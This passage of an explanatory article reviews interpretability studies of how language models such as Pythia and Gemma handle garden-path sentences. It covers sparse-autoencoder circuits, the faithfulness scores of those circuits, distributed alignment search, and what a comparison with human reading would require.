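The "signed" sentences are the same type as the earlier "attacked" example, and the "knew" sentences are the same type as "found". Hanna and Mueller dropped the "fed" type because Pythia gave neither continuation much probability. Pythia gave more probability to the continuation that fit the misleading reading for "signed", and to the one that fit the other reading for "knew".

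The first step was to split the model's states into parts that a person can interpret. A single number in a state often has several unrelated meanings. Hanna and Mueller mention one that was high for sentences about the meaning of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a state *x* as a much longer list of features *f* and then rebuild the state from it:

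f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

rebuilt x = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the autoencoder learns the tables *W* and the offsets *b*. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features, so most of the 32,768 features are zero for any given token. The active ones tend to have clearer meanings than the original numbers.

The second step was to measure each feature's indirect effect. This is the change in the model's preference between the two continuations when a researcher sets the feature to zero and leaves the rest of the input alone. Doing this separately for every feature would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimated it:

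estimated effect = the feature's activation × the slope of the preference

The slope is how fast the preference changes as the feature changes. If the relation is curved, the slope at one point can give a wrong estimate. Suppose the preference equals the square of the activation, and the activation is 1. Setting the feature to zero changes the preference by 1, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. Hanna and Mueller reduced such errors by averaging the slope over several points between zero and the actual activation. In this example the average slope is 1, so the estimate is correct.

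Finally, Hanna and Mueller kept every feature with an estimated effect above 0.1, along with the strongest links between features. Researchers call the result a circuit. The circuit for "knew" sentences had 155 features and the one for "signed" sentences had 65. They labelled each feature by hand after looking at the passages that activated it most.

### Syntax and irrelevant cues

Most features in the circuits were in the first layers and detected a single word each. One responded only to "the" and affected the model's preference, although that word should not favour either reading. Many influential features were active before the sentence had provided any relevant syntactic information. The researchers could not identify a meaning for others.

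Later layers contained many features that tracked grammatical structure. Some responded to subjects, some to objects, and some to places where a subordinate clause could end. In "the politician signed the bill", the subordinate clause ends at "bill" on the misleading reading and at "signed" on the other, so a feature for clause endings distinguishes the two readings.

To check these labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features directly. For "signed" sentences, they turned the subject detectors on and the object detectors off at "bill", and moved the end of the clause back to "signed". This reversed the model's preference. Making the opposite changes to the subject and object detectors reversed it for "knew" sentences, while changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The results held for nearly 8,000 sentences of each type from the larger benchmark, although they had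 used only 24 of each to find the features.

The random features were an easy comparison because most features are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature has no effect. Active features unrelated to syntax would have been a harder comparison. The researchers also set the chosen features to 2.0, when their average activations for each reading were only 0.27 to 0.41. Such a high setting shows that a feature can steer the output, but whether the model ordinarily uses the feature is a separate question, as *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) makes clear. The indirect effects are better evidence of ordinary use because they are based on the feature's actual activation.

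When Hanna and Mueller pushed Gemma towards the misleading reading of "knew" sentences, the probability of the full stop rose to 0.004 and that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. This reversed Gemma's preference between the two, but over 99% of the probability was on other continuations, so the change may have disrupted the model's prediction as well as its choice of structure.

### Two readings and a follow-up question

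At least some of the ambiguous sentences activated features for both readings. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, and the two averages could not have added up to more than 100% if every sentence had activated features for only one reading.

Hanna and Mueller also used probes, small networks trained to decode a property from a state. They trained the probes on sentences with known structures, then used them to estimate whether "bill" was the object of "signed". The probes gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. But they also gave some probability to the wrong reading in sentences that allowed only one, so some of the apparent ambiguity may come from the probes. This makes the active features better evidence.

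The researchers then gave Gemma complete sentences and asked questions about them. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Gemma answered 83% of such questions correctly for "knew" sentences and 71% for "signed" sentences. Pythia-70M could not do the task and tended to give the same answer to every question.

Changing the syntactic features from Gemma's earlier analysis had little effect on the accuracy of its answers, which suggests that it didn't use that analysis to answer the questions. The circuits for predicting and answering also shared no features for "knew" sentences and only 0.2% for "signed" sentences. The most influential features for the questions mainly promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of them responded to phrases of agreement, such as "Of course".

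Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repaired its first analysis nor built a new syntactic one. Their evidence against repair is fairly direct, but their evidence against a new analysis is weaker, because a general tendency to say yes cannot explain 83% accuracy on questions whose correct answers were balanced between yes and no. Something in the model must connect the answer to the sentence, and the circuit analysis did not identify it.

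### How much the circuits leave out

A circuit is a good account of a prediction only if it behaves like the whole model. Hanna and Mueller measured this with a faithfulness score, averaged over the sentences:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit only − preference with no features) / (preference of the full model − preference with no features)

A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference. The circuit for "knew" scored 0.20, and the one for "signed" scored 3.48. If the preference were 0 with no features and 2 in the full model, these circuits would give preferences of 0.4 and 6.96.

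The "knew" circuit therefore recovers only a fifth of the model's preference. The "signed" circuit overshoots by a factor of more than three, probably because it lacks features that counteract the preference. The calculation also favored the circuits by including all features from the embedding and the first layer, even those outside the circuit. For Gemma, the scores were 0.07 and 0.23.

The direct changes are evidence that the listed features affect the prediction. But these scores mean the lists are incomplete, so we can't infer from the feature counts how much of the model's processing is syntactic and how much relies on irrelevant cues. The missing features could raise either share. Reaching a score near 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma, which is too many to label by hand.

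The problem gets harder as models get larger. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains the shift by the needs of current safety work, such as investigating why models misbehave, and also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers who study next-word prediction don't need a complete account, but they do need one that covers the predictions they want to explain.

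### Moving a feature from one sentence to another

Newer studies of syntax often start from a hypothesis about what the model should represent, then search for it. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) applies one such method, distributed alignment search, to small models trained under limits meant to resemble a child's. "Who did the girl see" can end there because "who" stands for the person she saw, but "Did the girl see" still needs an object, such as "him".

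The method learns a direction *a* in the model's state that should record whether a word like "who" has appeared. If *a* has length one, a researcher can copy that information from the first sentence into the second with

new state = old state + (a · state from the other sentence − a · old state) × a

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if a state has only two numbers and *a* = (1, 0), copying from (5, 2) into (1, 7) gives (5, 7), changing only the first number. If the model then predicts a question mark instead of "him", the direction carries information that affects its prediction. The researchers repeated the search at 12 layers and six word positions.

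The method can also test how general a representation is. A direction learned from questions might also work in relative clauses such as "the boy who the girl saw", which share the structure of questions but not their wording. A rule tied to particular word sequences would be less likely to transfer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) reports such shared structure.

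Because the search selects whichever direction best changes the output, it may find one that the model does not normally use. Changing the model's state along that direction can activate a pathway that ordinary sentences leave inactive. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines how such spurious pathways can make a causal explanation look correct. Tests on new sentences, and on versions of the model that have not learned the construction, reduce this risk. Researchers can also miss a feature that matters, because other parts of the model sometimes compensate when it is removed and the output changes little.

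### What a match with people would require

Even with a complete and correct account of how GPT-2 processes a garden-path sentence, researchers could not call the process human-like without knowing how people do it, which is still disputed. Some theories hold that readers pursue one structure at a time, others that they keep several. Pythia's two active readings would be human-like under the second view but not under the first. The parser experiments by Timkey and colleagues did not settle which view is right.

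Each theory also gives researchers something different to look for in the model. If readers slow down because a word is improbable, researchers should measure the model's final probability for that word. If readers slow down because they are revising beliefs about structure, as *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* argues, researchers should measure how far the subject and object features change when "remained" appears. If readers rebuild the sentence, the model would need a process that does the same. Readers can stop and look back, but a base model runs every token through the same number of layers, however difficult the token is, so any rebuilding would have to fit into those layers or continue over later tokens.

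A convincing test would begin with a theory that predicts which sentences delay readers and by how much. Researchers would identify the corresponding step in the model, suppress it, and check that the extra surprisal disappears in garden-path sentences but not at ordinary unexpected words. The step would also have to be stronger in sentences that delay readers more. Hanna and Mueller showed that syntactic features influence Pythia's predictions before the misleading reading fails, but they did not compare those features with human reading times.
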